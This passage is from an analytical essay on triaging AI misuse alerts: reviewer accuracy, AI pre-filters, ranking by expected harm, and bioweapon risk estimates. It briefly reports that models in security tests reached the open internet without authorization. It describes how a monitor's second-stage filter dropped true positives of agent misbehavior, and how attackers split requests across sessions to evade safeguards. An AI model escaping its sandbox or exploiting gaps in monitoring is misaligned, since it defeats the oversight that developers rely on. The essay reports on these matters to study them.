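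In judgment tasks, however, people can also become too lenient about what counts as a rare case. When they sort items along a continuum without feedback and one category becomes rarer, they start to include milder examples in it. Levari and colleagues, who discovered this, found it even with written research proposals. As unethical proposals became rarer, volunteers began to reject harmless ones. Caruso and colleagues report that the direction of the drift depends largely on feedback. With feedback, people become too strict about what counts as a target, and without it they may become too lenient or not drift at all.

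Abuse reviewers rarely learn what a user did after they dismissed an alert. On this evidence, a reviewer who gets no feedback might start to mistake ordinary thrillers for real plots, while one whose supervisors constantly confirm dismissals might start to miss real plots. A company could find out which is happening by inserting both harmless and dangerous test cases into the review queue.

The experiments also used far more targets than an abuse queue contains. In most of them, 2–5% of trials had a target, and few went below 1%. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold rose roughly in proportion to the gap in prevalence, by 0.054 for each percentage point. If that pattern held at much lower prevalence, going from 1% to 1 in 10,500 would hardly matter, because the two are less than one percentage point apart. If people respond to ratios instead, a hundredfold drop could matter a great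 deal. The data mostly stop at 2%, so they can't show which is true, and 30% could be either a fair guess at reviewers' miss rate or much too low.

### False alerts that people wrongly confirm

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake and confirm alerts about innocent people. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) studied this in face recognition, where software matches two photographs to the same person and a human checks the match.

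The researchers recruited 801 people without training in comparing faces and showed each 12 pairs of photographs. Three pairs showed the same person. The other nine showed different people whom a commercial algorithm had scored as similar enough to match. Three of these nine would have passed only a loose security setting, at which the algorithm wrongly matches between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 pairs of strangers. Three would have passed a middle setting, and three a strict one, at which it wrongly matches between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. Without seeing the algorithm's result, participants rated on a seven-point scale how sure they were that the faces were of the same person or different people.

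People could catch the algorithms' false matches, but they caught fewer at stricter settings, probably because a strict setting removes the easy mistakes and leaves only nearly identical pairs. The pairs tested were the most similar in each range, so reviewers should do somewhat better on typical errors.

A classifier for weapons requests may well behave the same way, since the harmless conversations it still flags at a higher threshold are the ones that most resemble real attempts. Reviewers get fewer alerts, but the false ones are harder to recognize, so a company can't assume reviewers will be as accurate at a stricter threshold. The comparison is uncertain because face matching relies on abilities that reading does not, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment with conversations.

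Edakoth and colleagues tested four algorithms with similar error rates and found that people caught the mistakes of some more easily than those of others. A company choosing between two equally accurate classifiers could therefore show reviewers a sample of each one's false alerts and keep the classifier whose mistakes they catch more often.

### AI models as first readers

Language models can read everything without getting bored. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google could combine models with its human raters, and estimates that a human rating cost about 100 times as much as a model's.

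In one design, pre-filtering, a model reads the queue before people do and removes whatever is clearly harmless. It needs high recall, because nobody will read what it removes. It also needs high specificity (the share of harmless cases it removes), because otherwise the queue stays long.

Another design, rapid escalation, has the model pick out severe cases that can't wait. For this, Thomas and colleagues require a minimum precision, along with high recall so that the model misses few severe cases. The precision it needs depends on what escalation does. If the model's verdict takes effect with no human involved, every false positive hurts a user. If the model only moves a case to the front of the queue, a false positive delays another case. But in the worked example, a hundred reviewers read 4,800 alerts a day, so a model that moved 5% of the 100,000 false alerts to the front would fill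 their whole day.

Models can also decide cases alone, send a case to more raters when their verdict differs from a human's, or highlight passages that may break a rule. If a model decides a case alone, Thomas and colleagues advise against sending the appeal to the same model.

Google piloted a pre-filter on a live queue covering more than 20 policies. The pre-filter kept 95.1% of violating content and decided 41.5% of the queue without human help. In a separate experiment, human raters' precision and recall both rose by 9 to 11 percentage points when a model highlighted relevant passages for them.

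A filter like Google's would cut the staff needed for the catastrophic queue in the worked example from about 2,100 to about 1,230, but it would miss one real attempt every two days. The reduction in staff doesn't justify missing attempts at such serious harm. The filter is much better suited to ordinary content moderation, where a missed case means an insult stays online.

Those results came from PaLM 2, which Google has long since replaced. On test sets that were half violations and half harmless comments, PaLM 2 agreed with human raters 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the policy. Thomas and colleagues also mention a blog post by Weng and colleagues, who reported that GPT-4 nearly matched reviewers with limited training but did worse than experts. Current models are very likely better than both PaLM 2 and GPT-4.

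It is harder to say whether AI models now match expert reviewers, because the most detailed recent figures, including those for Claude's self-assessments of its conversations, compare models with other models. But Zhang and colleagues also report that since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found. This evidence doesn't depend on a human benchmark.

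Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents illustrates how a second AI reader can discard real cases along with false alarms. The system looks for misbehavior by the models rather than by users, but it has the same structure. One model flags suspicious sessions, a second stage removes common false positives, and staff read about 50 sessions a week. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, relays that the second stage cut false positives about 185-fold but, in two cases, also discarded most of the true positives.

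A 185-fold cut would reduce the 100,000 false alerts in the worked example to about 540, which 11 or 12 people could read in a day. If the filter also discarded more than half of the real alerts, fewer than five of the 9.5 would remain. thezvi argues that random losses would be tolerable, because a model that keeps misbehaving will eventually get caught, whereas predictable losses would leave a permanent blind spot. The argument for tolerating random losses is weaker for human misuse, because someone planning an attack may need only one conversation.

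### Mistakes that people and models share

A reviewer who works behind an AI filter can correct its false alarms but not its misses, because the reviewer never sees the missed cases. Recall therefore falls at every stage. If a classifier catches 95% of real attempts, a pre-filter keeps 95% of those, and a reviewer recognizes 70% of what is left, the company stops about 63% of attempts. A good filter does help the reviewer indirectly. With the ideal second filter in the earlier example, nearly 8% of alerts were real, and people spot real cases more reliably at that rate than at 1 in 10,500.

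Human reviewers and models also tend to fail on the same cases. Both judge intent from the same words, so a request that convincingly poses as vaccine research may fool both. A model judging its own conversation is particularly vulnerable because the user has just been trying to deceive it.

People can also adopt a model's mistakes. Thomas and colleagues warn that a rater who sees the model's explanation may just agree with it. A reviewer who first reads a note that the user appears to be writing a novel will probably read the conversation as research for a novel. Hiding the model's verdict until the reviewer has recorded an opinion would prevent this, which is why Edakoth and colleagues did so in their experiment. A company could still show the highlighted passages, which would keep at least some of the benefit Google measured.

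### Anthropic's search of contractor conversations

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a case in which an AI model did nearly all the reading. Anthropic pays outside contractors to converse with its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often with screening too weak to stop even the less capable kinds of attacker that Anthropic worries about.

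With no record of alerts to consult, Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message the contractors and other users of these platforms had sent, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. The search then narrowed quickly:

| | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From authorized red-teaming (deliberate attempts to elicit harmful answers) | 378 |
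| Remaining | 62 |
| Read by staff | 92 (all 62, plus 30 random red-teaming transcripts) |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served good or bad purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

Reading every exchange would have taken about 2.2 million hours at only one minute each, or more than 1,200 people working for a year. Reading the 92 transcripts took about 15 hours at ten minutes each. A company relying on people alone could realistically have read only a small sample.

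Anthropic could have read many more transcripts, however. At the same pace, one person could have read all 1,197 flagged transcripts in about five weeks. Skipping most of the red-teaming transcripts was the riskiest omission, because a red-teamer has a ready excuse for asking about pathogens. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got hired at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have served the attacker's purpose. That person's conversations would be among the 378 red-teaming transcripts, of which staff read only 30. If 30 random transcripts contain nothing bad, the whole group could still contain up to about 34 bad ones, at 95% confidence.

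The Next Web reports that a few of the contractors at data-labeling vendors exploited a flaw to get an access key, which they used to run models outside their assigned work.

The search is much weaker evidence of what Sonnet 5 missed. Nobody reports having read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, and even if someone had read 3,000 exchanges and found nothing, the rule of three would still allow for up to 133,000 bad ones overall. The classifiers had logged nothing, so Anthropic also had no second set of alerts to compare with Sonnet 5's. And if Sonnet 5 saw only what people typed, it could have missed an innocent-looking question that drew a dangerous answer.

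The authorized red-teaming could have served as a recall test, because it scattered known attempts to get harmful content through ordinary traffic. Sonnet 5 found 378 of these attempts, but calculating recall also requires the total number that red-teamers made in biology, which Anthropic may have on record but The Next Web doesn't report. If the total was 400, the model caught nearly all of them, but if it was 4,000, the model missed about nine out of ten. Even high recall would mainly show that the model catches the tricks red-teamers use.

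A search also covers only the traffic that someone thought to search. Anthropic wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Within weeks it had another example, from security tests of its models. On July 30 it had disclosed three tests in which models reached the open internet without authorization. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fourth case, from January, came to light only in August.

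## How can review time be ranked by expected harm?

Companies can read only a fraction of their alerts, so reviewers do the most good if they start with the alerts where an hour of reading prevents the most harm. They can compare alerts by expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Ranking by precision alone would put alerts about phishing emails, which are usually real, above alerts about biological weapons, which are almost always false. That ranking would ignore the size of the harm, since a phishing email involves little money and a biological weapon could kill millions of people.

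### What an hour of review is worth

Reading an alert prevents harm only if the alert is real, the attempt would have succeeded, and the reviewer stops something that software would have let through. Multiplying the chances of these three things by the size of the harm gives the expected harm that one review prevents. Dividing by the time the review takes gives the value of an hour:

value of an hour = p × c × s × H / t

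- p is the chance that the alert is real, which is the precision of the alerts in that queue.
- c is the chance that a real attempt would end in harm if no reviewer intervened.
- s is the chance that review prevents the harm when automation would not.
- H is the size of the harm, in dollars.
- t is the number of hours the review takes.

The table applies the formula to two queues. Because c is so uncertain for catastrophic misuse, that queue appears twice.

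| | Minor misuse | Catastrophic misuse, higher c | Catastrophic misuse, lower c |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| c | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| s | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| H | $500 | $10 trillion | $10 trillion |
| t | 0.05 hours | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Value of an hour | $4,500 | $60,000 | $600 |

The values of p roughly match the precision of the two classifiers in the earlier example, and the other numbers are assumptions. For minor misuse, c is 1 because H is already the average harm of a real case. A catastrophic alert gets half an hour instead of the earlier ten minutes because the reviewer has to study the account's history. At ten minutes per alert, an hour of this review would be worth three times as much.

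Reviewers should read catastrophic alerts first with the higher c and minor alerts first with the lower c. The two queues are equally worth reviewing when c is about 7.5 in a million, but no one can measure c that precisely because no terrorist has ever caused an epidemic.

Ranking alerts within one queue requires much less knowledge. If two alerts concern the same kind of weapon, H is the same for both and drops out of the comparison. The company only has to judge that one alert is, say, five times as likely to be real as the other.

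### How a second filter changes the ranking

The ideal second filter described earlier discards nearly all the false alerts and raises p to about 0.08. Even with c at 1 in a million, an hour of reading is then worth 0.08 × 0.000001 × 0.3 × $10 trillion / 0.5, or $480,000, about a hundred times the value of an hour on minor misuse. The value rises because the filter concentrates about 90% of the preventable harm into 54 hours of reading a day instead of 50,000, not because any attempt becomes more dangerous.

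Most of this gain disappears with the weaker filter from the earlier example, which makes many of the same mistakes as the classifier and leaves p at about 1 in 1,200. An hour of review would then be worth about $5,000, barely more than an hour spent on minor misuse. A company unsure how to rank its queues may learn more from testing its filters than from debating c, because it can measure p once there are few enough alerts to read.

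### Dividing hours between the queues

The company prevents the most harm when the last hour it spends on each queue prevents the same amount. If the last hour on biology alerts prevents $2,000 of harm and the last hour on fraud alerts prevents $5,000, moving one hour from biology to fraud prevents another $3,000. Moving more hours keeps reducing harm until the two amounts are equal or the company has read everything worthwhile in one of the queues.

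The next table uses the lower c and the ideal second filter.

| Alerts | Hours to read a day's alerts | Value of an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, kept by the second filter | 54 | $480,000 |
| Minor | about 52,000 | $4,500 |
| Catastrophic, discarded by the second filter | about 50,000 | about $60 |

A team with 500 hours a day should spend 54 on the filtered catastrophic alerts and the other 446 on minor misuse. Catastrophic alerts get only about a tenth of the time because reading all the promising ones takes 54 hours.

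This team would misjudge where to spend review time if it relied on averages. The catastrophic queue as a whole averages about $600 an hour, so the team might ignore it. The filtered alerts average $480,000 an hour, so the company might hire more people to read catastrophic alerts, but the next hour of review would go to discarded alerts and be worth about $60.

Minor alerts also vary in how much harm they involve. A scam run from 300 accounts may cost its victims far more than $500, while a fake review does almost no harm. If the company sorts both queues by score, the value of an hour of review falls gradually as reviewers work down each list. Reviewers should stop at the same value per hour in both queues, reading only the alerts above that cutoff. Hiring more reviewers lowers the cutoff.

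### Which waiting case to read first

Some alerts that deserve reading are more urgent than others. Under the cμ rule, a standard method from queueing theory (the mathematics of waiting lines), the reviewer always takes the case with the highest c × μ. Here c is the cost of leaving a case unread for another hour, not the chance of harm in the formula above, and μ is the number of such cases a reviewer can finish in an hour, or 1 / t. The rule is optimal when the cost of waiting grows at a steady rate, according to Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025), in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*.

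Suppose a phishing account costs its victims $22.50 for every hour it stays open and takes three minutes to review. A reviewer can check 20 such accounts an hour, so its score is $22.50 × 20, or $450. A biology alert that passed the second filter represents $240,000 of preventable harm, but the plot behind it would take months, so an hour's delay might lose only $100 of that. Each biology review takes half an hour, so the alert's score is $100 × 2, or $200. The phishing account should therefore be reviewed first, since delaying the biology review by three minutes would lose only about $5 of preventable harm.

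This order makes sense only if the team eventually reads every case. On an overloaded team, new phishing accounts would keep arriving and nobody would ever open the biology alert. A variant, the cμ/θ rule, addresses this by dividing the score by θ, the rate at which cases leave the queue unread, for instance because the damage is done. This converts the harm from each hour of waiting into all the harm still to come. If phishing accounts last ten hours on average and the biology plot lasts 100 days, the scores become $4,500 and $480,000, the same values the original formula gave for an hour of review, and the biology alert now goes first.

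Gocmen and colleagues show that both rules can fail when a company doesn't know how the harm from an unreviewed item will change over time. In their example, a text post and a video arrive every period, and a reviewer can check only one item per period. The text does 2 units of harm per period for five periods. The video does 3 units in its first period, then either does no more harm or goes viral and does 6 units in each of the next four. Both rules always choose the new video, because it does more harm now and is expected to do more in total (15 units against 10). A better plan is to review the text first, and then the video only if it goes viral.

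One method compares the loss from spending reviewer time on a case now with the expected loss from waiting one period and deciding again. In simulations with real YouTube view counts and invented probabilities of violation, it prevented as much harm as two existing rules while using 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. Social platforms score posts with versions of both rules.

The same idea could help with an ambiguous biology question, since the user's next conversation may show that the question was for coursework. But waiting is dangerous if a user who intends harm needs only one answer.

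### When software has already blocked the answer

If a classifier has already blocked a dangerous answer, a reviewer who reads the exchange does nothing more to prevent that answer. If review could catch only the occasional answer that slipped through, s might be 0.01 instead of 0.3, and an hour on the unfiltered catastrophic queue would be worth $20 with the lower c. Likewise, a reviewer can't prevent minor misuse that software has already stopped by correctly banning a phishing account.

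According to its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had planned to search past conversations for successful jailbreaks in addition to blocking dangerous answers, but it gave the search lower priority because it hadn't found the results actionable enough.

After a block, the person may still rephrase the question, open another account or switch to another company's model, so review has to focus on the person more than the message. The reviewer checks what else the account has asked and whether it belongs to a group, and the company can ban the user or make a referral. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. If so, a blocked request is an early warning that leaves time to act, and s can be well above zero.

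That expectation may be wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. thezvi considers this plausible because a would-be attacker may be stuck on only one problem, which one good answer could solve. A reviewer who reads that answer the next day can still alert the police, but the attacker will already have the information.

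Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests, and the group split its work across sessions so that none revealed the full purpose. A reviewer who judged each message separately could easily have missed the weapons program, which shows the value of reviewing people. Anthropic's investigators found it and banned the accounts, but by then the group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation tools that worked without Claude. The ban came too late to prevent all of the harm, so even a correct decision can have an s well below 1.

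Review is more useful where no classifier is blocking answers. In February 2026, Anthropic allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its biology classifiers, and a few hundred other users also had exemptions. The contractor conversations that The Next Web reported on also lacked this protection. Someone making a real attempt in such traffic would get an answer, so s is higher. But Anthropic checks exempt users before it lifts the restrictions, which should lower p. It considers an attack through an exempt account unlikely, though not implausible.

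### The cost of acting against harmless users

The formula so far counts only the harm that review prevents. Reviewers also make mistakes about innocent people, and a company should subtract the cost:

value of an hour = (p × c × s × H − (1 − p) × e × W) / t

Here e is the chance that a reviewer wrongly acts against a harmless user, and W is what the action costs that user. Suppose e is 1% and W is $5,000, perhaps because a researcher loses an account mid-project. On the unfiltered catastrophic queue, these mistakes cost about $100 per hour of review, a sixth of the $600 gained with the lower c. If a mistake sends armed police to the wrong home and W is $50,000, the cost is $1,000 an hour, and reviewing the queue does more harm than good.

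After the ideal second filter, mistakes at the same rate would cost about $920 an hour, compared with a gain of $480,000. Reviewers will probably make more mistakes on the harder false alerts that remain, but even if the error rate e rose to 10%, the cost would be only about $9,200 an hour.

Comparing these costs also gives a threshold for banning someone. With the lower c, stopping a real attempt is worth c × s × H, or $3 million. Since a wrongful ban costs $5,000, a company that followed the arithmetic would ban anyone with more than about a 1 in 600 chance of being dangerous. It would ban hundreds of innocent people for each real attacker. With the higher c, the threshold would be 1 in 60,000, and the company would ban everyone the classifier flagged, without review.

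A company can avoid this by using expected harm to decide whose case a reviewer opens first, and evidence about that user to decide what happens next. Opening an innocent person's case intrudes somewhat on their privacy, but a ban or a referral can harm them far more. W also grows if wrongful bans become common, since biologists would stop using the service for legitimate work.

Review can also help harmless users. WDBO reports that Anthropic's newer models, such as Claude Fable 5, restrict a wide range of dual-use biology queries (those with both peaceful and harmful uses). If software has mistakenly restricted a virologist's access, a reviewer who recognizes the mistake can restore it, which makes the second term of the formula a gain.

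### How much damage a catastrophe would do

COVID-19 offers the best guide to H. Anthropic's February 2026 report cites several estimates of the pandemic's cost. In mid-2020, the United Nations expected the world to lose nearly $8.5 trillion of output over two years. The International Monetary Fund projected a loss of $28 trillion from 2020 to 2025. An estimate for the United States alone, which included the monetary value of deaths and mental illness, was $16 trillion, with a range of $10 trillion to $22 trillion. The worked example's $10 trillion is therefore moderate for a pandemic of that size.

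In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) of GovAI, an AI governance research nonprofit, used records of past epidemics to estimate that an epidemic started by a lone attacker would kill about 2.5 million people. His range is 100,000 to 10 million. He values each life at about $8.75 million, a figure the US government uses to judge whether safety measures are worth their cost, so 2.5 million deaths come to about $22 trillion.

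Much of that estimate depends on very rare events. Most of the sources Righetti compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, mainly because of a small chance that one kills more than 100 million people. Without those extreme cases, the average is 400,000 to 1.1 million deaths, or roughly $4 trillion to $10 trillion.

H also varies greatly between alerts that might share a queue. Most biological attacks by terrorists between 1970 and 2019 involved anthrax, salmonella or ricin, and they killed nine people in total. An alert about ricin should therefore have a far smaller H than one about a virus that spreads between people. Anthropic likewise prioritizes biological threats that could start a pandemic over chemical ones, because an attacker would probably need many separate chemical attacks to do comparable damage, and the early ones would give the authorities a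 chance to intervene.

### How likely an attempt is to succeed

Anthropic argues in the same report that expected harm can be substantial even if attempts are rare, because a biological attack could do so much damage. It still rates its models' contribution to this risk as "very low but not negligible". Ranking alerts requires numbers, and Righetti provides the most useful ones for c.

Righetti considers a person or very small group who makes a known virus and releases it. The attacker has to succeed in the laboratory, obtain the materials and release the virus without getting caught, and then the virus has to spread. He puts the chance of the last step at about 20%, counting only outbreaks that kill at least 10,000 people. He estimates the chances of the earlier steps for three groups, both today and with a hypothetical AI system that can coach people through laboratory work and planning.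 Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that a serious attempt succeeds.

| Who makes the attempt | Without the AI coach | With the AI coach |
|---|---|---|
| Biologist with a doctorate and laboratory experience | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| Science or engineering graduate | 0.05% | 0.6% |
| Anyone else | 0.005% | 0.05% |

The chatbot adds 2.6 percentage points to the biologist's chance of success and about 0.5 to the graduate's, even though it only doubles the biologist's chance and multiplies the graduate's by 11. A reviewer with two equally suspicious alerts should therefore usually open the trained biologist's first, though cutting off the chatbot would still leave the biologist with half the chance of success.

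Most of these figures are well above the values of c in the worked example. Righetti counts only people who put at least a month of work into making a virus, and most people who type a dangerous request never do that. His rates, applied to everyone in the three groups, imply two or three such people a year worldwide. The worked example assumed ten real attempts a day on one chatbot, which makes sense only if "real" includes anyone who sincerely asks for help.

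A company has to define a real attempt the same way for p and for c. If every sincere request counts, p is higher but c is tiny, whereas if only people who would persist for months count, c may be around 1% but p is far below 1 in 10,000. Combining p from the broad definition with c from the narrow one would enormously overestimate the harm.

### How far experts disagree

Righetti estimates a 0.15% chance per year that a lone attacker causes an epidemic, rising to about 1% if the attacker has an AI coach. The increase amounts to 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. His 90% ranges run from 0.02% to 1.4% without the coach and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model and came to similar medians, but some of their individual ranges didn't overlap.

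A larger group disagreed just as widely. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

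The dispute is partly about how much AI helps a beginner in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which people with minimal laboratory experience attempted five tasks modeled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. Parry and colleagues report that the trial had 153 participants and lasted eight weeks. Of the participants with only the internet, 6.6% completed the three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had AI models, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to complete them, and virologists' forecasts were further off than superforecasters'.

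By contrast, in a two-day trial of written planning that Anthropic describes in its February report, people who used Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% for their plans to acquire a biological weapon, while people with only the internet scored 25%. All the plans still contained critical failures. AI may therefore have helped with planning long before it helped with laboratory work. Both trials used 2025 models, and current ones are much more capable, so neither result is an upper limit on c today.

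Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the result of the laboratory trial. Thirty kept their estimate of outbreak risk, 26 lowered it and nine raised it, and the median fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7%. Even a large change in laboratory skill would roughly double the risk, because an attacker faces other obstacles.

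An earlier survey suggests that forecasters don't always follow such predictions about themselves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median forecast of 46 experts was also 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. Parry and colleagues surveyed a different group after that, and its median was still 0.3%. These forecasters may have doubted that the test mattered, or may have expected safeguards to work. In a related scenario, the experts in the earlier survey thought that measures against jailbreaks and checks on synthetic DNA orders would together cut the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%.

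Published estimates usually report medians, but expected harm depends on the mean, which can be very different when uncertainty is this lopsided. Righetti's central estimate without the AI coach is about 2,000 deaths a year, with a range of 146 to 35,000. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal (symmetrical on a scale of powers of ten), the mean is about four times the median. A company could avoid using the median in place of the mean by simulating the whole range, as Righetti does. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes a similar procedure, in which experts use results such as benchmark scores to estimate the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds, and a simulation combines their estimates into a distribution of risk.

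### Checking the assumptions against yearly totals

These forecasts are too uncertain to settle c, but they can rule out some values. Ten real attempts a day make 3,650 a year. If 1 in 10,000 succeeded, one chatbot would contribute to a $10 trillion disaster about every three years, far more often than nearly every forecast implies. At 1 in a million, the yearly risk would be about 0.37%, close to the forecasters' 0.3%. Even that rate is high, since their figure includes laboratory accidents and attackers who never use a chatbot. Given ten attempts a day, the lower c is much more believable, and reviewing the unfiltered catastrophic queue is worth about $600 an hour or less.

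The harm assumed for minor misuse is probably too high as well. A million cases a day at $500 each would cost $182 billion a year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), cybercrime losses reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, whether or not AI was involved. The true total is higher, because many victims report nothing and a chatbot has users outside the United States. Still, $50 per case is more plausible than $500, and it would reduce the value of an hour spent reviewing minor misuse to $450.

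With these corrections, the two unfiltered queues are worth about the same, so we can't rank them with confidence. The case for reading the filtered catastrophic alerts first is much stronger, because reviewing them is worth $480,000 an hour. Even if c were another hundred times lower, that value would still match the original $4,500 for minor misuse.

### Do tiny probabilities of vast harm take over?

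Ranking by expected harm is open to an objection often called Pascal's mugging. In this thought experiment, an unarmed stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward for it, or threatens an astronomical harm if you refuse. However little you believe the stranger, the stakes can be so large that handing it over has the higher expected value. Similarly, anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster could claim all of a company's review time.

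The formula is vulnerable to this problem. Suppose someone argues that an attack could kill all 8 billion people. At $8.75 million per life, H becomes $70,000 trillion. Even if c were 1 in a billion, an hour on the unfiltered catastrophic queue would be worth about $4,200, close to the value assumed for minor misuse. If c were 1 in a trillion, the hour would be worth about $4. No evidence can distinguish these two probabilities. Righetti notes that people already struggle to tell an event that happens once in 100 years from one that happens once in 1,000 or 10,000, and that psychological biases affect their guesses.

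One reply is to limit H and c to values that evidence supports. Past pandemics give a range for H, and yearly forecasts restrict the product of p and c. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows that the company considers it implausible for a pathogen alone, even a newly designed one, to cause human extinction, but expects that such a weapon could do at least ten times the damage of COVID-19.

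With limits like these, the catastrophic risk no longer overwhelms everything else. A 0.3% yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss is an expected loss of $30 billion a year, similar to the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI. With the lower c, the chance that any single alert leads to disaster is only about 1 in 10 billion because the total risk is spread over more than 36 million alerts a year. A company that dismissed every alert as too improbable to matter would be ignoring a total risk of about 0.37% a year, and people routinely insure their homes against risks of that size.

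Diminishing returns also limit how much review time should go to catastrophic alerts. With the ideal filter, reviewers finish the valuable ones in 54 hours a day. Multiplying H by ten would make those hours ten times as valuable but wouldn't add any more of them. Reviewing the discarded alerts would then be worth about $600 an hour, still well below $4,500. This reply depends on the filter and on H being bounded. If H could grow without limit, even the discarded alerts would eventually take priority.

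A company can also discount probabilities that have little evidence behind them. When staff rank alerts by rough guesses, the alerts at the top tend to be those whose harm they overestimated, and the errors are largest for outcomes nobody has observed. The company could give every catastrophic alert the c that fits the yearly forecasts, and raise it only for evidence about the particular user, such as laboratory training or an attempt to buy equipment, not because a reviewer has imagined a frightening scenario.

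Discounting can go too far, because a very low estimate may come from a bad model. Suppose a company estimates c at 1 in a million but admits a 1% chance that its reasoning is wrong and the true value is 1 in 1,000. Its overall estimate should be about 11 in a million, which would put the unfiltered catastrophic queue ahead of minor misuse. thezvi makes a related criticism of Anthropic's estimates for newly designed weapons, which range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. He thinks even the top of that range is too low for a threat that Anthropic calls especially uncertain.

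The historical record may also understate how often people try. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving ricin in the United States this century, or one every three years, but some experts told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

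## Should a fixed share of review be reserved for catastrophic cases?

When a company ranks all its alerts by expected harm, one guess can determine whether anyone reads the catastrophic ones. In the worked example, lowering the assumed chance that a real attempt ends in disaster moved the unfiltered catastrophic queue from first place to last. To avoid depending on that guess, the company could reserve some review hours for catastrophic cases. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how good the estimates are, how much harm the other queues contain, and how offenders respond.

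### Four ways to divide the hours

The company could reserve nothing and rank every alert by expected harm. Gocmen and colleagues describe social platforms that score posts roughly this way. If the company's estimates are right, a reserve can't help, because it either gives catastrophic alerts the hours they would have got anyway or takes hours from other alerts where review would have prevented more harm.

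Strict ranking relies on poor risk estimates. Forecasters' estimates of the yearly outbreak risk differed 200-fold, so a manager with a backlog of fraud cases can justify using a low one. Strict ranking also performs badly when the number of alerts varies. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019), a study of security alerts, criticizes an earlier method for making analysts investigate every higher-priority alert before any lower-priority one. A later method capped the time spent on each type of alert, so no single type could take up the whole day.

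Another policy is to keep a specialist team on catastrophic cases whatever the backlog elsewhere. A mass-casualty attack can't be undone, and a company can't train a virologist in the week that alerts double. Without protected hours, reviewers also tend to spend their time on complaints from fraud victims and banned users rather than on preventing an epidemic that hasn't happened. Anthropic's practice suggests that it gives catastrophic cases some priority. In May 2026, its staff further investigated a request about dangerous virus research even though a classifier had already blocked every exchange. This one case doesn't show that the company would do the same regardless of its backlog.

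The main objection is that a team with reserved hours can always fill them. If it runs out of promising alerts, it can lower the threshold and read the ones that the second filter discarded. In the worked example, reviewing those alerts prevents only about $60 of harm an hour, while reviewing minor misuse prevents at least $450. Since the hours can't go to any other queue, nobody has much reason to notice the waste.

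A third view puts common abuse first, because its victims are certain and the total harm is large. Someone who loses their savings today has certainly been harmed, while the average unfiltered catastrophic alert has about a 1 in 10 billion chance of leading to disaster. Regulators and campaigners come closest to this view. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. But calling for fast action on a common harm is a weaker position, because it at most implies that weapons cases should wait.

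A large total doesn't make an hour of review valuable, however, because software can handle most common abuse without a reviewer.

The remaining option is to guarantee every kind of victim a minimum of reviewers' attention and allocate only the rest by rank. Without that minimum, victims of a low-ranked abuse may get no attention, however many there are. *Robust and fair work allocation* (Allouah, Kroer and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at Meta, describes a stronger version for social media. This version gives each category of content enough reviewer hours for its forecast workload, then divides the spare hours fairly.

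Their method assumes that the company has more hours than forecast work, which an overloaded team does not. Such a team has to set minimums well below the workload, and there is no formula for how far below. Guaranteeing ten hours a day to each of 40 categories would use 400 of the 500 hours in the worked example. Staff could also get more time for their own category by splitting it in two.

### How minor is minor misuse?

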